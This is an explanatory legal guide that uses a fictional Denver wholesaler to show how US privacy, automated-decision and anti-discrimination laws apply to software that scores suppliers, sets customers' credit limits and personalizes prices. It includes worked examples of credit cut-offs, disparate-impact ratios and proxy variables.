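# How US privacy and anti-discrimination law applies to AI decisions about suppliers, customers and prices

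## The decisions, the laws and the basic terms

Companies in the United States use software models to choose and rank suppliers, decide which customers to serve and on what terms, and set prices. No single federal statute governs these uses. Companies' legal duties come from civil-rights, credit and consumer-protection laws, many of them decades older than the software, and from newer state laws on privacy, automated decisions and pricing.

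Privacy law shows the piecemeal approach most clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) describes separate federal statutes for health data, financial data, children's data, telecommunications data and credit reports, but no general federal privacy law. States have filled much of the gap. The same report counted at least 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws in August 2025, and *The State of Privacy* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, counted 21 by June 2026.

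### A wholesaler with three models

Larkmoor Supply, a fictional company used here as an example, sells restaurant equipment from a warehouse in Denver. It buys from about 400 suppliers, ranging from multinational manufacturers to one-person workshops. Its main customers are restaurants and caterers, which usually pay after delivery. Consumers anywhere in the country, including California and New York City, can also order items such as a pan or a mixer from its website.

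Larkmoor uses a supplier model to score every firm that sells to it, from 0 to 100, on delivery times, defects, prices and signs of financial trouble. Suppliers that score below 60 lose their place on the approved list. A credit model limits how much each restaurant or caterer may owe at one time. On the website, a pricing model sets the price each visitor sees, using what Larkmoor knows or can guess about them.

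### How a score becomes a decision

Larkmoor builds its credit model from several years of records on past buyers, including whether each one paid more than 60 days late. Software then searches for the weights that would have best predicted those outcomes. People still choose the records, the inputs and the outcome to predict, and much of the legal trouble starts with those choices.

Suppose the model uses three inputs: the share of a buyer's past invoices that it paid late (L), its years in business (Y), and the share of Larkmoor's other buyers in the same postal code who became seriously late payers (N). The software might arrive at this formula:

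z = −1.5 + 4L − 0.2Y + 5N

A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the score. For example, suppose a restaurant paid a quarter of its invoices late, has been open for three years, and is in a postal code where N is 8 percent. Its z is −1.5 + 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.7, so its score is 0.33, or a 33 percent chance of serious late payment.

Larkmoor turns the score into a decision by setting a cut-off, which is a business choice. If a good account earns the company $3,000 a year and a bad one costs it $7,000, credit breaks even at a risk of 30 percent, because 0.7 × $3,000 equals 0.3 × $7,000. So Larkmoor asks every buyer above 30 percent to pay in advance. Buyers between 20 and 30 percent get a $5,000 limit, and safer buyers get more. The restaurant's risk is 33 percent, so it gets no credit.

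The same restaurant, with the same payment record, would get the $5,000 limit if it were in a postal code where N is 2 percent, because its z would drop to −1.0 and its risk to 27 percent.

The supplier model works much the same way, with a cut-off of 60 points. The pricing model has no cut-off; it estimates how likely a visitor is to buy at each possible price and picks the price with the highest expected profit. Say a pan costs Larkmoor $60. If a visitor has a 50 percent chance of buying at $100 and a 40 percent chance at $120, the expected profits are $20 and $24, so the visitor sees $120. Another visitor has been comparing prices on rival sites, so their chance of buying at $120 is only 25 percent. The expected profit at that price falls to $15, and this visitor sees $100.

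Many commercial models replace the simple sum with thousands of decision trees or a neural network, which makes it much harder to explain a buyer's score. A company may also have a person, such as a credit manager, review the close cases before it makes a decision. Neither change necessarily takes a system outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's new act on automated decisions, covers technology that uses personal data to compute scores or rankings that "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. That description can fit both a three-input formula and a neural network.

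### The layers of law and who enforces them

Federal statutes form the top layer, and each covers a field of business or a type of conduct. For Larkmoor, four matter most:

- Section 1981, a civil-rights provision that dates from 1866, gives people the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. Private plaintiffs enforce it by suing.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in credit, including credit to businesses. Rejected applicants can sue. So can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act against most creditors that are not banks.
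- The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates consumer reports, the files that credit bureaus and similar firms sell about individuals. Agencies enforce it, and individuals can sue under many of its provisions, though not all.
- Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most lines of trade. The FTC enforces it, and private parties have no right to sue under it.

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which can issue rules or guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* explains the difference. A legislative rule has legal effect because the agency makes it using power that Congress delegated, typically after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Guidance requires less procedure and generally does not bind companies or the agency itself. There is wide agreement that policy statements, in which an agency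 announces how it intends to act, are nonbinding, but less agreement about interpretive rules, which give an agency's reading of existing law.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is a binding rule. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised it so that, from July 21, it no longer recognizes disparate-impact claims (defined below). The bureau first had to publish a proposal, which drew roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). But a rule ranks below the statute it implements, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute, so a lender that relies on the new text is taking some risk.

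The FTC's proposed policy on personalized pricing, released on August 19, 2026, is guidance. It would require businesses to disclose that they personalize prices and what types of data they use, according to the Associated Press report *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026). But the FTC could not penalize Larkmoor just for breaching a final version. The agency would need to show that hiding the personalization was unfair or deceptive under Section 5, and Larkmoor could contest that. A company would still be unwise to dismiss the policy, since it indicates which cases the agency wants to bring. Some may come soon, because in October the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, indicated that investigations were already under way, according to the law-firm alert *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (Wiley, 2026).

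The Congressional Research Service found that most comprehensive state privacy laws give the state attorney general sole authority to enforce them, typically with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Many also require the attorney general to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. California is the main exception, because its attorney general shares enforcement with a dedicated privacy agency, which also writes binding regulations. Consumers there can sue only over certain data breaches.

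Colorado's new act follows the more common pattern. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. It leaves older remedies in place. A caterer in Denver could not sue Larkmoor under the act for a missing notice, but could still bring a discrimination claim if the state's civil-rights law covers the refusal. The act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

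Because so much depends on attorneys general, elections can change a company's exposure even when the statutes stay the same. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress on technology. Iowa and Texas already have comprehensive privacy laws for those offices to enforce.

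Cities have begun to pass their own pricing laws. On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44–5 to bar businesses from using customers' personal data to charge them different prices for the same product. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. For a website that shows thousands of prices a day, the fines could quickly become large. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. Seattle's ordinance is much narrower. According to Wiley, it covers only grocery chains with at least 20 locations and starts in September 2027, so Larkmoor can ignore it.

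These layers mostly add to one another. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but most federal privacy statutes set minimum requirements that states can exceed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act displaces more state law than the others do, because Congress wanted to avoid a patchwork of conflicting state rules on credit reports. Courts have read even its preemption provision narrowly. In one case that the Congressional Research Service discusses, a federal appeals court upheld a Nevada law that requires debt collectors to notify debtors and wait 60 days before reporting a medical debt. The safe assumption for Larkmoor is that a sale to a consumer in New York City has to satisfy federal, state and city law.

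### Personal data, profiling and discrimination

Most state privacy laws define *personal data* as information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an individual, such as the browsing history of a shopper who has logged in to Larkmoor's website. The laws generally exclude publicly available information and data that no longer identifies anyone.

*Profiling* is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them. Larkmoor profiles a shopper when its pricing model uses that browsing history to estimate whether the shopper will look for a better price elsewhere. Most of the state privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling only where it has legal or similarly significant effects. A difference of a few dollars in the price of a pan may well not be significant enough.

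The next two terms come from discrimination law, which covers protected traits such as race, sex, religion and national origin, though the list varies by statute. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. If a Larkmoor analyst set the credit model to subtract points from restaurants whose owners have Spanish surnames, that would be disparate treatment, even though software did the subtracting.

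*Disparate impact* requires no such intent. It occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose that under its 30 percent cut-off, Larkmoor refuses credit to 36 of every 100 Latino-owned restaurants and 18 of every 100 others, though nobody intended that result. The gap alone does not prove a violation. Where a statute allows disparate-impact claims, courts apply a three-step test that also considers business need and less discriminatory alternatives. Some statutes do not allow these claims, and the bureau is trying to remove them from credit law by rewriting Regulation B.

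A *proxy* is an input that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. The postal code in the credit model is a likely example. In a city where neighborhoods divide along racial lines, it carries information about race even though the formula doesn't include race, and it was enough to change a $5,000 limit to a refusal. If Larkmoor chose postal codes to screen out owners of a particular race, that is disparate treatment, but if it chose them because they improved the predictions, the question is whether they have a disparate impact. Removing the postal code may not fix the problem, since delivery routes or the location of a buyer's bank can carry much of the same information.

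The laws that apply to a model depend on what Larkmoor uses it to decide and whom the decision affects. Colorado's act, for instance, lists financial and lending services among its covered fields, but not the choice of suppliers or ordinary retail prices.

| Model | Federal law | State and city law |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier model | Section 1981 | Civil-rights laws that cover business contracts; privacy laws, if the supplier is an individual they protect |
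| Credit model | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B; Section 1981; Fair Credit Reporting Act, if Larkmoor uses a consumer report on an owner | Civil-rights laws; Colorado and California rules on automated decisions, if the buyer is an individual they protect |
| Pricing model | Section 5 of the FTC Act; Section 1981 | Privacy laws; civil-rights laws; state laws on personalized pricing; New York City's ban, once in force |

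## Which suppliers and customers the privacy laws protect

State privacy laws give rights to *consumers*, and each statute defines that word differently. The definition determines whether a supplier, or an employee who buys equipment for a restaurant chain, has any rights over the data in Larkmoor's models.

### Residents in California, households elsewhere

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 as the first comprehensive state privacy law, has the widest definition of a consumer. The text reproduced by the software company Proteus-Cyber defines one as "a natural person who is a California resident". A natural person is a human being, not a company. The person's reason for dealing with the business doesn't matter, so a shopper in Fresno and a self-employed welder who sells shelving to Larkmoor are both consumers.

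Other states' privacy laws protect residents only when they act for themselves or their households, not in a commercial or employment capacity. The National Law Review's *Oklahoma's New Privacy Law Sweeps In* (2026) describes this "traditional" definition of a consumer as common to every state law outside California. Oklahoma's law will protect a Tulsa welder when she buys a pan for her kitchen but not when she sends Larkmoor an invoice.

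The gap matters most for business-contact data, such as the name, work email address and phone number of the person who handles an account. California used to exempt most of this data, but the exemption expired at the start of 2023. A manufacturer's sales representative who lives in California can now ask Larkmoor for a copy of the data it holds about him, including a buyer's notes on their phone calls, and ask it to correct or delete that data. His colleague in Denver has none of these rights under Colorado's general privacy act.

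Larkmoor's location does not exempt it from these laws. The law professor Solove (2026) explains in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that all of these statutes apply to out-of-state companies that do business in the state or collect data about its residents. Larkmoor therefore needs to know where each person lives and in what capacity they are dealing with it.

### How many laws, and which companies

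As of early December 2026, 19 states have comprehensive privacy laws in force. The technology trade association CCIA counts 23 enacted laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), but four of those passed this year and have not taken effect. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws start on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1, 2027, and Vermont's on January 1, 2028. Some lawyers count one more because they include Florida's Digital Bill of Rights, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP leaves out as too narrow, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

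Most of the laws exempt small businesses, though they measure size differently. The table gives the tests for California and the states whose rules are about to change. It draws on Jackson Lewis for California, Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) for the four new laws, and the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) for Delaware.

| State | Size tests (meeting any one is enough) |
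|---|---|
| California | Gross revenue above an inflation-adjusted figure; buying, selling or sharing the data of 100,000 residents or households; half of revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Delaware, from January 1, 2027 | Data on 10,000 residents (35,000 until then); data on 5,000 residents and more than 20 percent of revenue from selling data |
| Louisiana | Gross revenue above $25 million; buying, receiving, selling or sharing the data of 75,000 residents, households or devices; half of revenue from selling data |
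| Oklahoma | Data on 100,000 residents; data on 25,000 residents and more than half of revenue from selling data |
| Alabama | Data on more than 25,000 residents; more than 25 percent of revenue from selling data |
| Vermont | Data on 35,000 residents; sensitive data on 3,000 residents; offering for sale the data of 3,000 residents |

California's revenue threshold has been $26.625 million since January 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). The state adjusts it every two years, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), expects it to be about $28 million for 2027.

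Suppose Larkmoor has revenue of $40 million and 150 employees, never sells personal data, and holds data on 12,000 people in Delaware and 30,000 each in Oklahoma and Alabama. It meets the revenue tests in California and Louisiana, however few customers it has there. Delaware's law will also cover it from January 1, even if its business stays the same. Oklahoma's law doesn't cover it. Alabama's would, but it exempts companies with fewer than 500 employees that do not sell personal data.

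### Exemptions for financial and credit data

Every state law also makes exceptions where federal privacy statutes apply. Two of these statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, matter for lending and scoring. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs how financial institutions handle their customers' data.

Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont exempt both the financial institutions and the data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act from their privacy laws, while California exempts only the data. A bank in Los Angeles therefore does not have to apply California's law to its customers' checking account data, but it must apply the law to its records on the freelance photographers it hires, because those records are unrelated to a financial product.

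California's exemption for credit reports is similarly limited. The text, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 15. Exemptions*, exempts an activity only "to the extent" that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates it, and only if the company uses the information as that act authorizes. A company that obtains a credit file without a lawful purpose therefore violates the federal act and loses the state exemption. Neither exemption stops Californians from suing over a data breach.

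The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption is of little use to Larkmoor because the act protects people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household use, and a restaurant's trade account is for business.

### How the automated-decision rules move the line

From January 1, 2027, companies must also comply with California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and with Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189. Both add duties, such as notifying the person affected, for decisions in listed fields, but they treat suppliers very differently.

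California keeps its definition of consumer and its size tests but adds two conditions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require that the technology replace or substantially replace human decision-making, and that the decision be a *significant decision*. A company avoids the first condition if a person with authority to change the outcome understands the model's output and weighs it along with other relevant information. A Larkmoor buyer who reads a supplier's file before dropping the supplier probably meets that standard, but one who clicks "approve" on a list of 40 names does not.

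The list of significant decisions includes "employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation". That covers some suppliers, but the regulations don't define independent contracting. Under that heading they list hiring, the assignment of work to employees, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. These terms fit a person who sells labor, such as a self-employed technician who installs ovens for Larkmoor. Larkmoor less clearly "hires" a potter when it buys 200 bowls from him, so an ordinary purchase of goods probably isn't a significant decision.

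Colorado's act covers more companies and, in some respects, more people. Zweifel-Keegan points out that it has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits. The Colorado General Assembly took the household definition in the state's privacy act and added employees, job applicants and "any individual" whose access or eligibility a company evaluates in a consequential decision. The act applies even if a person makes the final choice, as long as the technology materially influences the decision.

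For work, though, Colorado's act covers only employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". Larkmoor creates no such relationship when it chooses between two independent suppliers, so the act doesn't apply even if software makes the whole decision. Most supplier choices fall outside the act for that reason.

Colorado may be stricter than California for financial firms. Its act has no general exemption for banks or for data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and makes an exception only for disclosures that the federal act forbids. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), the Colorado act covers several kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt.

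Colorado's attorney general may soon clarify some of these boundaries. The office filed draft rules in August and must adopt final ones before January 1, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The act requires the rules to cover disclosures and consumer rights, but it does not require the office to decide which business owners count as consumers.

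### A corporation scored on company data

An incorporated manufacturer in Fresno sells ovens to Larkmoor. The supplier model scores it on late deliveries, defects, prices and published accounts, and its score drops from 71 to 58. Larkmoor removes it from the approved list.

No state privacy law applies to that score, because a corporation is not a natural person and none of the inputs describes one. The ADMT rules don't apply either, because in both states they cover only technology that processes personal data. The size of the loss makes no difference, even if Larkmoor was the manufacturer's largest customer.

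California law still covers the manufacturer's sales manager, whose contact details and emails Larkmoor keeps. Suppose Larkmoor adds her average time to answer a complaint to the model's inputs. That figure is personal information about a California resident, and she could ask to see it. But the decision to drop her employer would probably not be a significant decision about her, because Larkmoor neither hires nor pays her.

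### A one-owner firm and its owner's credit file

Dana Ruiz repairs mixers for Larkmoor as a sole proprietor, so she and the business are legally the same person. The supplier model combines her repair times and customer complaints with her personal credit file. She has missed two loan payments, her score falls to 55, and the software ends her contract without human review.

If Ruiz lives in Oakland, California law applies because she is a resident. Ending her contract looks like the "termination" of an independent contractor, so the ADMT rules probably apply as well. Larkmoor's best argument is that its use of the credit file is exempt from the state statute because the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs it. But the exemption covers only what that Act regulates, and the model also used repair times and complaints that no credit bureau supplied, so Larkmoor would have trouble exempting the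 whole decision. It may owe Ruiz a separate federal notice because it used the credit file.

The answer is less certain if Ruiz runs the business through a limited liability company. Her credit file is still information about her, so the general California statute protects it, subject to the same exemption. But Larkmoor could argue that it ended a contract with a company and did not deny Ruiz herself anything. That argument is weaker because she is the only person who does the work and Larkmoor judged the company partly by her private debts, but the regulations don't settle the question.

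If Ruiz lives in Denver, Colorado's privacy act doesn't protect her as a supplier, because she is acting commercially. The new ADMT act doesn't cover the end of her contract either, unless she was really an employee.

Ruiz's position changes if she asks Larkmoor for 60 days' credit to buy spare parts and the credit model rejects the request. Colorado's act covers a "financial or lending service", without defining the phrase or limiting it to household loans, and Ruiz seems to be an individual whose eligibility Larkmoor has evaluated. Larkmoor could reply that the definitions are circular, because a consumer includes anyone evaluated in a consequential decision, while a consequential decision is one about a consumer. A court could use that circularity to justify confining the act to household borrowing. But the words "any individual" favor Ruiz, and a cautious company would treat her as covered.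 California defines lending to include any "extension of credit", so a refusal without human involvement would trigger that state's ADMT rules too.

### A freelance driver ranked by an app

Larkmoor uses freelance drivers for local deliveries in several cities. An app ranks them on punctuality, customer ratings and the share of jobs they accept. It offers the best routes to the highest-ranked drivers, pays them more per delivery, and suspends anyone whose rating drops below a fixed level.

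California's privacy law applies to all the data behind the ranking of a driver who lives in Sacramento, but the ADMT rules apply to only some uses of that ranking. The regulations list the allocation or assignment of work "for employees", so using the ranking to assign routes to freelancers is not a significant decision. The rules on per-assignment pay, suspension and termination are not limited to employees, so Larkmoor owes the driver ADMT duties when the app sets her pay or suspends her, if no qualified person reviews the result.

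A driver whose ranking is so low that she never receives a route could argue that the app has effectively suspended her or denied her an independent contracting opportunity. Larkmoor would answer that the regulations define that phrase and cover work assignment only for employees. The text favors Larkmoor, but the argument weakens if the app gives her no jobs for weeks, because the effect is then hard to distinguish from a suspension.

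A driver in Denver has less protection because Colorado's privacy act excludes people acting in a commercial or employment capacity, and the ADMT act covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship. The ADMT act takes its definition of employee from the state's wage law, under which it matters whether the worker is free from the company's control in fact as well as on paper, so the contract's label doesn't settle the worker's status. If the app sets the driver's hours and routes and punishes refusals, the driver may be an employee, and Larkmoor would then have duties under the act. The act would also apply if Larkmoor used the ranking to pick freelancers for staff jobs.

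### A purchasing manager whose browsing shapes a quote

A purchasing manager for a hotel group logs in to Larkmoor's website with her work account. She looks at a convection oven nine times over three days and downloads its installation guide. The pricing model infers that she needs the oven quickly and quotes the hotel group $6,300 instead of $5,900.

If a hotel group's employee shops for an oven for the company and lives in California, the state's general privacy law protects her browsing history, even though her employer would pay for the oven. The law also protects inferences about her, since California's definition of profiling includes predictions about a person's interests and behavior. The hotel group has no rights under the law because it is a company. California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) do not apply, because the price of an oven is not on their list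 of significant decisions.

Larkmoor still has to justify its use of the data. The California regulations require a company's purposes to match what the consumer would reasonably expect, which depends partly on their relationship and on how clearly the company disclosed the purpose. A buyer expects a seller to use her clicks to show her the right oven, but she may well not expect it to use them to raise her employer's price by $400. If the use fails that test and is not compatible with the original reason for collecting the data, Larkmoor needs her consent.

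If the manager lives in Denver, neither Colorado statute covers the quote, because she was browsing for her employer and ordinary equipment prices are not a covered field. In California, where she lives matters more than where the hotel is. A California resident who manages a hotel in Reno, Nevada, is a California consumer, but a Reno resident who manages a hotel in California is not.

Accounts used for both work and personal purchases are harder to classify. If the Denver manager uses the same account one evening to buy a pan for her own kitchen, she is acting for her household, and Colorado's privacy act protects the data from that visit if Larkmoor is large enough for the act to apply. Larkmoor can try to separate work browsing from personal browsing, but a login rarely shows which is which, so treating the whole account as protected is likely to be cheaper.

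## Discrimination in decisions about customers

Privacy laws protect customers only in certain states and, outside California, only when they act for their households. Federal discrimination law applies in every state and also protects business customers, but each statute covers only particular transactions and traits, and most require the customer to prove that the company meant to discriminate. A restaurant that Larkmoor refuses credit therefore has a far better chance in court than a shopper who pays $20 too much for a pan.

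### What the main statutes cover

| Law | Decisions | Traits | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any aspect of a credit transaction, for households and businesses | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer-credit rights | Disparate treatment; courts and agencies disagree on whether disparate impact is enough |
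| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Disparate treatment or disparate impact |
| Section 1981 | Making, performing and enforcing contracts | Race, including ancestry and ethnic background | Intent, and that race changed the outcome |
| Civil Rights Act of 1964, Title II | Service in hotels, restaurants, gas stations and entertainment venues | Race, color, religion, national origin | Disparate treatment; the status of impact claims is unsettled |
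| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title III | Service in most businesses open to the public, including shops | Disability | Disparate treatment, or a criterion with a discriminatory effect |
| California's Unruh Civil Rights Act | Service and prices in "all business establishments" | A long list that includes race, sex, religion, disability, primary language and immigration status | Intent, except where the company has violated the Americans with Disabilities Act |

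The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to Larkmoor's credit model because Larkmoor regularly lets restaurants pay after delivery, which makes it a creditor. The Act covers credit limits as well as refusals. If Larkmoor gave a restaurant a $5,000 limit instead of $15,000 because of the owner's national origin, it would break the law even though it had granted credit.

The Fair Housing Act applies to a landlord's tenant-scoring software and a mortgage lender's credit model, but not to an oven seller's decisions about its customers. Among the statutes that protect customers, it is the one under which disparate-impact claims are most secure. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. It relied largely on wording that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which it read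 as referring to the results of an action rather than the motive.

Section 1981 covers nearly every sale Larkmoor makes, but it is harder to use. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that they would have received the contract or better terms if not for their race. That is easy to check when race is one of a model's inputs, since anyone with access to the model can change that input and run it again, but much harder when the model uses a postal code instead of race.

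Title II of the 1964 act, one of the two public-accommodations laws, does not cover ordinary retail stores, and it lets private plaintiffs win an order to stop the discrimination but no damages. The other, the disability law, does cover shops, and it prohibits some criteria because of their effects alone. If Larkmoor's fraud filter blocks visitors whose browsing looks automated, and so shuts out blind shoppers who use screen-reading software, it could violate the disability law even though nobody intended that effect. Courts disagree on whether a website without a physical shop counts as a place of public accommodation, and California's courts have mostly said no.

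California's Unruh Act of 1959 fills more of the gap. It applies to prices as well as refusals and carries minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a state appeals court let a claim go ahead against the dating app, which charged users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for a premium service and younger users $9.99 or $14.99. Age is not on the act's list of traits, but California courts treat the list as examples. Larkmoor would be open to the same claim if its pricing model added a surcharge for older shoppers. If the model instead charged more to people who don't compare prices, and those people tended to be older, the claim would probably fail for lack of intent to discriminate.

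### Why retailers face fewer rules than lenders

Congress wrote these laws one market at a time. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in places such as hotels and restaurants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Congress has never passed a general law on discrimination in retail prices.

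One justification for the difference is that a shopper who dislikes a price can usually go elsewhere, while a refused mortgage can keep a family out of a neighborhood for years. Credit applicants also have more evidence of how they were treated, because they fill in a form and are usually entitled to reasons for a refusal, while a shopper sees a single price and does not know what anyone else paid.

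In *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), Angwin, Mattu and Larson of the news site ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to see a higher price. The company attributed its prices to local costs and competition. If that was true, the customers had no claim under Section 1981, because they had no proof of intent. Credit and housing laws did not apply.

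Insurance has more rules than retail, most of them set by states because Congress largely leaves the industry to them. State insurance codes have long banned "unfair discrimination", which traditionally means charging different prices to people who pose the same risk. Under that definition, a factor that accurately predicts claims is usually allowed, even if it raises prices more for one racial group.

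### The three-step test for disparate impact

Disparate-impact law began with employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that employees without those qualifications did well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Courts later built a three-step test from such cases. When a customer sues, the customer must first prove that a policy causes a disparity. The company must then prove that the policy serves a real business need. If it does, the customer can still win by proving that another policy would serve the need with a smaller disparity.

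For the first step, suppose Larkmoor tightens its credit cut-off after a bad year. It now approves 42 of every 100 Latino-owned restaurants that apply and 60 of every 100 other applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 42 / 60 = 0.70.

Many companies compare this ratio with 0.80, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring and has never been a legal standard in credit law. Larkmoor would need to approve 48 Latino-owned restaurants instead of 42 to reach 0.80. The rule is a reasonable way to flag decisions for closer review, but the ratio can mislead in several ways.

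The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 18 points or more would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time if Larkmoor were equally likely to approve both groups. With 10 in each group, approvals of 6 and 4 give an even lower ratio, 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. With 10,000 in each group and approval rates of 60 and 57 percent, the ratio is high, at 0.95, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

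The result also depends on whether Larkmoor compares approvals or refusals. Under the old cut-off, it approved 82 percent of other restaurants and 64 percent of Latino-owned ones, a ratio of 0.78. Under the tighter cut-off, it approves 60 percent and 42 percent. The gap is still 18 percentage points, but the ratio has fallen to 0.70, so the disparity in approvals is worse. Latino-owned restaurants used to be twice as likely to be refused (36 percent against 18) and are now 1.45 times as likely (58 against 40), so the disparity in refusals is smaller.

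A ratio does not show what caused a disparity, and *Inclusive Communities* requires plaintiffs to connect the disparity to a specific policy. The model counts years in business, so some of the gap might arise because the Latino-owned restaurants in Larkmoor's records are newer on average. A plaintiff who blames the postal code would want to rerun the model with the same neighborhood figure for everyone and see how much the gap shrinks.

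At the second step, Larkmoor has to defend the input that causes the gap, and the standard for doing so varies. The old version of Regulation B required a "legitimate business need", while the housing department's rule requires the practice to be necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Larkmoor would help its case by showing that the neighborhood figure improves predictions for its own buyers after the model accounts for their payment history. A vendor's general assurance that location predicts risk would be weaker evidence.

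The third step is to compare models. In this example each group has 100 applicants, a good account earns $3,000 and a bad one costs $7,000, as before.

| Model | Others approved | Latino-owned approved | Ratio | Bad accounts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 15 | $156,000 |
| Without postal codes | 57 | 47 | 0.82 | 20 | $112,000 |
| Bank-balance data instead of postal codes | 58 | 50 | 0.86 | 17 | $154,000 |

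Deleting the postal code costs Larkmoor 28 percent of its profit, so a court would probably not call that an adequate alternative. Replacing the postal code with data on each restaurant's bank balance costs about 1 percent and narrows the gap further. Whether a court would accept this replacement depends on how strictly it reads the standard. Under the old Regulation B, the test was whether a fairer method could reasonably meet the need "as well". A strict reading would excuse Larkmoor because its profit would be $154,000 instead of $156,000, but a difference that small could easily disappear with next year's applicants, and the word "reasonably" suggests some tolerance.

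### When a postal code becomes disparate treatment

Disparate treatment differs from disparate impact in requiring intent. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now gives the clearest statement of how this applies to proxies in credit decisions. The rule abandoned disparate impact but still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

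If a Larkmoor manager complained about "that part of town" and an analyst then added postal codes to the model, that would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. So would evidence that Larkmoor regularly overrode the postal-code penalty for white owners but enforced it against Latino owners.

The case is harder if software picked the postal code only because it improved the predictions, and Larkmoor keeps it after learning from a test that it causes most of the gap. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it, so Larkmoor's knowledge alone does not prove intent. But if Larkmoor also turned down the bank-balance model, which was almost as profitable, a jury might doubt that better prediction was the real reason for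 keeping the postal code.

Larkmoor can learn more by checking what the postal code actually measures. Say that 20 percent of buyers in high-risk postal codes pay seriously late, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. That looks like useful information about location. Now suppose Larkmoor has, or can estimate, the owners' ethnicity, and finds that Latino-owned restaurants pay late 24 percent of the time in both kinds of area, while others do so 8 percent of the time in both. Latino owners make up three-quarters of buyers in the high-risk areas and one-quarter elsewhere, which accounts for the whole difference:

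- High-risk areas: 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 8 = 20 percent
- Other areas: 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 8 = 12 percent

In this example, the postal code adds nothing except a guess at the owner's ethnicity. If the 20 and 12 percent rates instead held within each group, the code would provide information about local trade. The first result doesn't prove that anyone intended to discriminate, but Larkmoor would struggle to explain why it kept using the postal code after seeing that result.

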